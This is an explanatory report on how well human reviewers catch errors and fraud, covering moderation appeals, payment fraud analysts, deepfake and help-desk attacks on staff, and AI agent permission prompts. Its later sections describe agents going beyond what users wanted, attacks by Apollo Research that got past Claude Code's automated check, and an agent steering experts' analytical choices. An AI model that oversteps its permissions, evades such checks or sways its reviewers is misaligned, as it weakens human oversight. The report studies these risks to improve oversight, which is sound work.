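Repeated reviews can turn a small false-override rate into a large one. Suppose moderators wrongly remove a harmless post 2% of the time, and each report leads to a new, independent review. After 50 reports, there is a 64% chance that the post has been removed. Platforms can prevent this by treating repeated reports as one case. The DSA also requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend processing reports from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones.

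Attackers can also pose as an authority. Platforms normally give police private user data only in response to a legal order, but staff may release it without one if someone's life seems to be in danger. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that in 2021 Apple and Meta had given users' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who sent forged emergency requests. Some of the forgeries came from hacked police email accounts. The staff had little time to check the requests and good reason to fear refusing a genuine one.

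Staff who would spot a forgery can still be bribed. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2022 that Meta had dismissed or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the improper takeover of user accounts, in some cases allegedly for bribes. Some had used an internal tool meant to help users who were locked out. Ordinary accuracy checks can easily miss this abuse, because someone who sells one decision a week may make thousands of others correctly. Support staff at banks face similar pressure.

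### What successful appeals show

The best argument for keeping people in moderation is how often platforms reverse their own decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions in about two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million decisions that would have stood without appeals. The figures don't separate decisions by software from decisions by people.

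The DSA allows software to make the first decision, but Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, which a platform may not make "solely on the basis of automated means". According to the law's preamble, the aim is fair and non-arbitrary outcomes. Human review also makes practical sense because software that has misread a joke will probably misread it again, whereas a person can consider the user's explanation. The rule guarantees a person's involvement, but a reviewer who rubber-stamps the software's answer adds little protection.

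A reversal doesn't prove that the second reviewer was right, either. When trained people disagree as often as they did in the Twitter study, a second reviewer will overturn some decisions even if they are no more accurate than the first. The user may also have supplied new information.

The 30% covers only decisions that users appealed. The table shows two hypothetical platforms that each remove 10,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly.

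| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 200 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 233 | 467 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |
| Share of all removals that were wrong | 2% | 20% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes as Platform A, but appeals against its decisions succeed just as often because most of the users it has wronged don't appeal. They may not know that they can, or may not think the post is worth the trouble.

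Disputes that go further are even less typical. The DSA lets users take a case to an independent settlement body, and the Commission says these bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled against platforms in more than three quarters of its early decisions, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Some of those rulings were automatic because the platform had not sent the disputed content. Courthouse News reports that campaign groups have submitted large batches of complaints about racist posts that platforms had left up.

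Successful appeals set a minimum for the number of mistakes. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. By the platform's own standards, at least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrong, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. If the platform had promised an error rate of at most 3%, it broke that promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken.

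In one quarter, TikTok removed 175 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million. If every reinstatement corrected a mistaken removal from that quarter, at least 4.8% of the removals were wrong. TikTok's EU report implies an error rate of only 2.4% for automated removals. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different regions and periods, but a regulator could reasonably ask TikTok to calculate both for the same set of videos.

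A low number of reversals on appeal doesn't show that moderators make few errors, because a platform can reduce reversals by hiding the appeal button. To estimate the error rate, someone has to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including decisions to leave posts up.

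## When do fraudsters target the reviewer instead of the system?

Banks and online shops screen payments much as platforms screen posts. Software decides the clear cases, and people judge the doubtful ones. Fraudsters profit from mistakes, and they can choose whether to try to fool the software or the staff.

### From a score to an analyst's decision

Fraud software scores each payment by how likely it is to be fraudulent, and the firm decides which scores need a person's attention. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online retailer whose software scored orders from 0 to 1,000. The software automatically approved orders that scored below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declined the 3.2% with the highest scores. The rest went to a fraud analyst, who could see the addresses,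 the goods, the location of the buyer's device and the card's history. The analyst could approve the order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer.

Even with a good model, most alerts can be false, because genuine payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its model flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the genuine ones. Analysts then receive 90 true alerts and 999 false ones. In general, if a share *p* of payments is fraudulent, and the model flags a share *t* of the fraudulent payments and *u* of the genuine ones, the share of alerts that are true is

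p·t / [p·t + (1 − p)·u]

| Genuine payments the model flags | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

If the model flagged every fraud but still flagged 1% of genuine payments, the share of alerts that were actual fraud would rise only from 8% to 9%. The analysts' workload depends almost entirely on how often the model flags genuine payments.

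### What fraud analysts add

Two experiments tested whether the software's scores help analysts decide. In the first, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts past orders from the same retailer's doubtful range. The analysts were right about 62% of the orders when they saw only the order details. When they also saw the score, they decided faster but were right only 51% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. Explanations listing the six factors that most influenced the score raised accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%.

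The drop from 62% to 51% may be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 200 orders. The sample was also unrealistic because half of the orders were fraudulent, a far larger share than the analysts were used to. They caught only 36% of the frauds without the score and 25% with it.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the true share of fraud, 15%. This time the score raised accuracy, from 76.6% to 82.2%. The analysts had first judged the orders without scores, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, although they felt more confident. Explanations built from irrelevant details, such as the seconds on the order's timestamp, worked about as well as real ones.

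An analyst who approved every order would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts. But the study assumed that approving a fraudulent order costs the retailer three times the order's value, including the further fraud that lax checks attract. It assumed that declining a genuine order costs 0.8 times its value, because the customer may pay another way or never return. The table applies the analysts' error rates to 1,000 doubtful orders of equal value.

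| | Frauds stopped, of 150 | Genuine orders declined, of 850 | Right decisions | Loss, in order values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 850 | 450 |
| Analysts without the score | 73 | 159 | 764 | 358 |
| Analysts with the score | 74 | 102 | 822 | 310 |

By this estimate, analysts with the score made more mistakes than approving every order would have, but they cut the loss by almost a third. The score itself helped less than the accuracy figures suggest. Analysts who had it declined fewer genuine orders but missed about as many frauds, and the researchers found no significant saving when they used the orders' actual values. Neither experiment tested letting the software decide the doubtful orders alone with a single cut-off, so they don't show whether the analysts did better than the software would have.

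The score also reduced the share of orders that analysts escalated from 5.9% to 2.2%. The study counted ten minutes for each escalation, so this drop explains most of the time saved. But escalation is when someone may contact the customer, and a firm that measures its analysts by speed gives them a reason to skip it.

### Matching a face to a photograph

Passport offices must judge whether two pictures show the same person, and people are bad at this when they don't know the face. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 passport officers at their desks in Sydney. Students presented cards linked to a photograph of either themselves or a similar-looking student. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones. Experienced officers did no better than recent recruits, perhaps because officers rarely learn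 whether their decisions were right.

When fraud is rare, human reviewers, like software, can reject more genuine applicants than impostors. Some reports estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, officers with these error rates would turn away about 28 genuine applicants for every impostor they caught. At a real counter, they presumably give people the benefit of the doubt more often, and so miss more impostors. Long sessions and time pressure make people worse at matching faces, according to research that *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reviews.

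Software can help by finding faces that a person would never find. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied a system that compared each applicant with over a million passport photographs and listed the eight most similar. A reviewer then decided whether any of the eight showed the applicant. A match could mean that the applicant already held a passport under another name. In a US benchmark, the software had placed the right face among its top eight in about 90% of searches.

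Passport staff who used the system at work gave the right answer for 48.1% of the lists. Untrained participants, mostly students, scored 47.6%, and specialist examiners scored 69.1%. White and colleagues concluded that the human step roughly halves the accuracy that the software's benchmark score suggests. The test may have been easier than real passport work, because the researchers put the right face in half of the lists. In a passport office the right face would hardly ever be there, and people miss more targets when they are rare.

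The software has since improved far more than people could. The US standards agency NIST reported in 2018 that the best program failed to find a matching photograph in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. With good photographs, most of the remaining errors are likely to come from the person who reviews the list, who can dismiss a match the software found but cannot add one it missed. A person or a rule still has to reject the lookalikes, because the software lists eight faces even for an honest applicant. Those lookalikes become more convincing as the collection it searches grows.

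In the Sydney test, the impostors were ordinary students, and the researchers had to choose each one's photograph from a small group. A determined impostor can look for the passport of someone who resembles them, or change their appearance to match the photo, so the 14% probably understates the risk they pose.

### Three attacks on staff

In January 2024, fraudsters deceived an employee who had authority to release money at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. He received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer. According to Fortune (2024), he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the officer and other colleagues. The South China Morning Post reported that he then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. Arup lost HK$200 million, or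 about $25.6 million.

Arup said the fraud had not compromised any of its internal systems, according to WebJosh's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*. The fraudsters apparently did not need to break a technical check, because the employee could make the payments himself. His first judgement was right, but he changed it because of new evidence that came from the same people who had sent the request.

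Criminals used bribes instead of deception to get customers' details from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Coinbase (2025) disclosed in a regulatory filing that the criminals had paid several support workers outside the United States to copy the details. The workers could read this data but could not move customers' money, and the theft did not expose any passwords. The criminals used the details to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them funds. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay.

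Here, too, nobody had to defeat a technical check, since the workers needed access to the data for their jobs. Coinbase's monitoring had detected improper access months before the extortion email, and the company had dismissed the workers involved. It concluded that the incidents belonged to one campaign only after the email arrived. According to Fortune (2025), a lawsuit alleges that an employee of the outsourcing firm TaskUs in India began stealing data in September 2024. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) quoted Coinbase's chief executive as saying that a former support agent had been arrested there.

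The breach affected 69,461 people, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase admits data breach affected 69,000 customers*. Coinbase paid $311.2 million in 2025 to reimburse customers and cover legal costs, according to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). That is about $4,500 per person affected, although many of them lost nothing.

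The attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025 appears to have exploited the power to reset access. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the intruders got in by "sophisticated impersonation" and that a third party was involved, but he did not say whom they had deceived. The Independent's *M&S hackers tricked IT help desk workers to access company systems* (2025) relayed a report that the attackers had used a similar tactic to one at another retailer, the Co-op, where they got an employee's password reset. The Grocer mentions reports that they used the log-ins of two employees of Tata Consultancy Services, a contractor. Tata said the attack had not compromised any of its systems or users.

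Marks & Spencer used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. If the reports about the help desk are right, the attackers got round this check by persuading help desk staff to let them in. Help desks need the power to reset accounts because employees lose phones and forget passwords. Norman pointed out that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and that an attacker had to be lucky only once.

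Norman estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance. Marks & Spencer's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) suggests that estimate was about right. Adjusted profit fell by £210 million and would have fallen by about £310 million without a £100 million insurance payment, though the attack was not the only influence on the year's trading. Adjusted profit excludes another £131.3 million in costs that the company recorded for the incident.

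The Co-op's experience shows that a quick response to a deception can limit the damage. Criminals impersonated a colleague and reset an account, but the company noticed within minutes and stopped them from installing ransomware, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the Co-op's evidence to MPs. The attackers still copied personal data on all 6.5 million members, as the Co-op's chief executive acknowledged in July 2025.

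### Can staff recognise a cloned voice?

An employee who takes a request by phone may rely on recognising the caller's voice. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested how well listeners can detect cloned voices in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025). Listeners judged a cloned voice to belong to the same person as the real recording about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI-generated ones only about 60% of the time.

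The listeners did not know the speakers, and a close colleague might do better. But help-desk workers seldom know the employees who call them, and they hear them over a phone line. As with the fraud analysts, nearly all the cases they handle are genuine, so a worker who challenged every caller who sounded slightly odd would mostly challenge honest people with colds or bad connections. Training people to tell cloned voices from real ones is likely to help less as cloning improves.

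### When staff stop a fraud

People also prevent frauds that software would miss. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a Ferrari executive had received a call about a confidential deal from someone using an imitation of the chief executive's voice. The executive became suspicious, as the Arup employee had, but he asked a question that the fraudster could not answer: which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him. The caller hung up.

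Bank staff can notice when a fraudster has deceived a customer. A payment that a real customer makes from their own account may look normal to software, but a cashier can see that the customer is frightened or is repeating a story someone has taught them. Under the Banking Protocol, staff at UK bank branches can call the police if they suspect this kind of fraud. The trade body UK Finance credited it with preventing about £45 million of losses in 2020. That is the industry's own figure, and it doesn't account for the genuine customers whom staff questioned or delayed. Even so, making an honest customer wait an hour does far less harm than letting an elderly customer lose their savings.

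When someone claiming to be a colleague or supplier makes a request, the standard precaution is a call-back. The employee ends the conversation and phones the supposed requester on a number the firm already had. This protects against even a convincing fake voice or video, because the fraudster usually cannot answer calls to that number.

The Arup case supports call-backs, though it is only one case. Business Insider reported that the employee discovered the fraud about a week later, when he contacted headquarters. A call before the first transfer would have prevented the loss, and a call right after it would have limited the loss to about HK$13 million, if the 15 transfers were of equal size.

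Call-backs take time, and an employee who believes that the chief financial officer wants secrecy may not dare to make one, so it helps if the firm requires them for everyone, including its directors. A caller must not be able to change the number on file just by asking. Call-backs do not help when the customer has been deceived, because the customer will tell the bank that the payment is genuine. They also would not have stopped the Coinbase theft, because the support workers knew whom they were helping.

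### Which powers attract fraudsters

The Arup employee and the help-desk worker had override power, or something close to it, so they were worth deceiving however careful they were with ordinary cases. A cashier who delays a suspicious payment has only a veto. People can abuse a veto too, as false complaints to content moderators show, but a thief seldom profits from stopping someone else's payment.

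The size of the power matters as much as its direction. Suppose one employee in 200 would fall for a fraud like the one at Arup. With $25.6 million at stake, each attempt would bring the fraudsters $128,000 on average, enough to pay for extensive preparation. If call-backs worked and an employee could release at most $50,000 in total without one, the average would fall to $250. Employees would be just as easy to deceive, but few fraudsters would find it worth the effort.

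The risk from support workers who only read customer files is easy to overlook because they don't seem to be deciding anything. After the theft, Coinbase added identity checks on large withdrawals from the accounts it had flagged, which makes stolen details harder to turn into money. It could also let each worker open only the account of the customer they are currently helping, so that they have much less to sell.

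## Do people catch dangerous actions when they approve an AI agent's every step?

A developer working with an AI agent can be in much the same position as the Arup employee, because some actions need the developer's approval. Agents act through tools that let them, for example, run code or send messages to other agents, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic. Most of the evidence on approval concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

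A permission prompt shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for a yes or no. Some systems ask only about certain actions. In the research software that *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes, an agent can edit files in the user's project without asking, but it must ask before writing to the user's other files because it could otherwise change its own permissions. Claude Code originally asked about every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Developers faced dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

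The text of a command may not make its consequences clear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Checking the finished program might not reveal such a mistake, because an action's effects may never appear in the code (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

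Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so careful users would approve nearly all of them too, which makes the approval rate weak evidence for Anthropic's view that many users click without reading. Users' settings are better evidence that they tire of the prompts. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

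### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

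The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model decides whether an action may go ahead. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check showed no such decline. Attention fades during long watches, as Mackworth found, and the testers may also have learned from a run of harmless prompts that reading them was pointless. But Anthropic does not report whether it chose the command's position at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

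### Adding a veto or the power to release

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The two therefore blocked the same 137 commands, and 110 got past both. Readers can use these counts to calculate how the two would have performed together under different rules.

| Who decides | Dangerous commands blocked, of 1,053 | Catch rate |
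|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Veto-only review (person can also block what the check allows) | 943 | 89.6% |
| Person can release what the check blocks | 137 | 13.0% |

Veto-only review raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the check's mistakes, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they blocked six. The commands the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise as dangerous, so the two safeguards partly failed for the same reason (a partial common-cause failure).

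Whether the extra catches are worthwhile depends on how much work they take. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a developer spends five seconds on each prompt. At the study's rates, the veto would stop one more dangerous command for every 1.75 million prompts, which would take about 2,400 hours to read. A company might accept that much work to save its main database, but not to save a file it can restore from a backup.

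Letting people overrule the automated check when it flags a command could do far more harm. If they behaved as they did in the study, they would approve 800 of the 937 commands it had blocked, leaving only 13.0% of the dangerous commands blocked. That is slightly worse than having no automated check, because people would no longer be asked about the six dangerous commands that they caught and the check missed.

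People would probably be more careful with flagged commands. In the study, the dangerous command arrived as one more routine prompt, but a flag would warn the user that something might be wrong. Flags would also be rarer than ordinary prompts, and a larger share of them would involve dangerous commands. In a test on Anthropic employees' work, an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, if one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the check catches 89% of those, about 18% of flagged commands would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all commands. The searches of luggage images showed that people find more targets when targets are common. But more than four in five flags would still be false alarms, and clinicians who receive many irrelevant alerts come to dismiss most of them.

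Claude Code lets users approve some of the actions its check blocks. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, but it may ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to ordinary approval prompts. If users are as inattentive as the testers were, the sessions with the most suspicious behaviour then get the weaker safeguard. Anthropic no longer lets users approve some blocked actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site. To carry those out, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

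### How well the study reflects real work

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work longer without interruption, so an independent team should repeat the study. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, because the code wasn't theirs and they would have lost nothing if the agent had deleted a database.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they also had much less of the knowledge that makes a user's judgement valuable. When a developer asks an agent to tidy up, only the developer knows whether that includes the shared branches. The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught faulty scores because they had information that the software lacked.

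On the other hand, the planted command was clearly dangerous, and people would presumably miss more of the subtler ones. In real use, dangerous actions are often reasonable steps taken too far. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this, but a user eager to share the report might have approved it.

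Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the study gives no false-override rate. Even a 13.6% catch rate can be worth having when there is no automated check. Suppose users refuse 3% of harmless commands, and a dangerous command does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. By the earlier formula, review then reduces harm if more than about one command in 4,500 is dangerous, not counting the user's time.

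### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model rated how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

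These percentages don't establish that auto mode is safer, because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose ten sessions in every 100,000 cause serious harm in both modes, and the safety systems flag all ten. If they also flag 149 harmless sessions with manual approval and 407 with auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the modes are equally dangerous. This could happen if, for example, a command that auto mode blocks also makes the safety systems more likely to flag the session.

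Users also chose their own mode. Those who worked on live systems may have kept manual approval because they had more to lose, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Those who chose auto mode may have given the agent longer and harder tasks, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. A fair test would assign the mode at random and count the harm in all sessions.

### What the automated check misses

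Automated checks miss dangerous actions too. In a test that Anthropic reported in March 2026, an automated check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which agents had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Users are well placed to catch such mistakes because they know what they agreed to.

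Attackers can look for other gaps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past the check, and 12% succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the check, 7% succeeded, although the second figure includes some attacks Anthropic had studied while making the changes. Because Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, these rates don't show how often the check fails in ordinary use.

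Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. A human reviewer usually reads those explanations and so lacks this protection.

Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions manually when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice is compatible with the study if such changes are rare enough to examine one by one and the user knows what each is for. But auto mode replaces the approval prompts, so a user who returns to manual approval apparently loses the automated check. Going by the study's counts, it would be safer to keep that check and also let the user veto actions.

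### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. One reason may be that plans cover decisions that users expect to make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while the agent makes most decisions about how to do it.

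Many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous actions. A sound plan can also lead to a dangerous step. The agent that tried to publish a report turned to the public site only after the upload had failed, so a plan written beforehand would probably not have mentioned the site. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Reviewing plans can correct a misunderstanding about the goal, but something still has to check dangerous steps when the agent attempts them.

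Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and instead intervene when they see a problem. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

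The interruptions are weak evidence that users are catching dangerous actions. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption may also come too late. Only 0.8% of agents' actions on Anthropic's public programming interface appeared to be irreversible, but approval beforehand matters most for those actions.

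### More output than people can read

Watching an agent instead of approving its steps still takes time. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. The company estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results:

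| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output, and code usually takes longer to understand than prose. Much of the output is probably routine and not worth reading, but someone has to decide which parts to skip. Anthropic's staff use agents more heavily than most people do.

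Agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An employee with several idle agents has a reason to approve quickly, and the agents do little to show which request to read first. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

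### Designing oversight around people

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that developers and employers should redesign oversight to support the people doing it. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Judging an agent's work takes attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task, and people lose these as they hand over more of the work and approve more of the results. The person approving an action often also wants the task finished, and so has a reason not to object.

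Mitchell and her co-authors also warn of a feedback loop. Companies use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve confident summaries and oversimplified plans, training may produce agents that offer more of them, which would make problems even harder for users to notice. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

The paper proposes that agents ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and group related changes so that the user can review them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. Anthropic's study tested reviewers in this last way, and other companies could run the same kind of test on their own developers. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to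 judge performance.

Mitchell and her co-authors reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas a user has to authorise an agent's actions while keeping track of a plan that is still unfolding. The testers' falling refusal rate gives this argument some support, at least over a single session. Mitchell and her co-authors also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because people need attention and judgement to use them and are losing both.

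Asking users for approval less often seems the most promising proposal, because it reduces both the repetition and the amount they have to read. Making users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation seems less promising. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, and an extra step at each of 200 prompts a day would add to the fatigue.

Users could also answer some questions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without professional software backgrounds set one standing rule for each kind of consequence before a simulated agent began work on everyday tasks. Such rules could reduce repeated questions, but whether an action is acceptable can depend on context. For example, a rule allowing an agent to delete old branches might also allow it to delete shared ones. If a rule requires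 the agent to ask, the user still has to decide each time.

Companies that sell agents increasingly agree that step-by-step approval works poorly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has made a similar argument, though Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon would profit if customers dropped human checkpoints. Amazon's agent service can let a person change the details of a proposed action or add missing information before it runs, instead of only approving or refusing it. A user could then limit a deletion to the branches on their own machine, which makes better use of their knowledge of what they wanted than a refusal does.

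## Can an AI persuade the person who is reviewing it?

A person who reviews an AI agent's work usually reads the agent's own account of it, and a persuasive account can lead the reviewer to approve bad work. An agent may argue honestly for one of several reasonable options. Its training may have made its answers convincing without making them correct. It may also deceive the reviewer deliberately, for example by posing as someone else. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

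### Honest advice that settles the question

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October, tested whether experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. People commonly assume they do, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The trial recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a treatment or policy. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that was deciding whether to extend its advice scheme to all farms or end it.

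*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analysts had to make. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and compare the farms' levels of output or their changes over time. They could assess all members or only the farms that had enrolled, and weight farms equally or by production. A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

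The analysts chose the agent's side on 86% of these decisions, when chance would have produced 50%. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The trial therefore measures deference, not a catch rate or a false-override rate. The agent seems to have improved the work in other ways. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

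The agent's assigned side had a weaker and uncertain effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but a difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if the agent had no influence. The four earlier analytical decisions may have mattered more. In an unplanned analysis, the sides assigned to the agent on those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If this result holds up, a reviewer who disputes only an agent's conclusion intervenes too late, because the choice of what to measure has already largely determined the recommendation.

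When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they had not just forgotten what they did. The trial cannot distinguish participants who found the arguments convincing from any who just went along with them. In both cases, an employer who asks reviewers to write down their reasons, as a check on rubber-stamping, may receive the agent's reasons presented as the reviewer's own.

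People also give incomplete accounts of how other people influence them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents relied on those prices as heavily as the students did, but only the students readily admitted it. The agents largely denied it and credited their own judgement.

Participants often had no opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had already taken a position changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with about 7% when it agreed. Research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably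 change how far people followed the agent, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

The agent argued for a side because the researchers told it to, so an ordinary agent may press its views less, but it will still have them. An agent without an assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. Suppose five organisations face one of these choices, and each organisation's analyst, working alone, would be equally likely to pick either option. All five would agree about 6% of the time. If each analyst used an agent with the same preference and followed it 86% of the time, all five would agree 47% of the time. Someone who compared the five reports could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

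The trial has other limits. It used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The main effect is far too large for any of these limits to explain, but analysts who knew the cooperative well might have had firmer views about what to measure.

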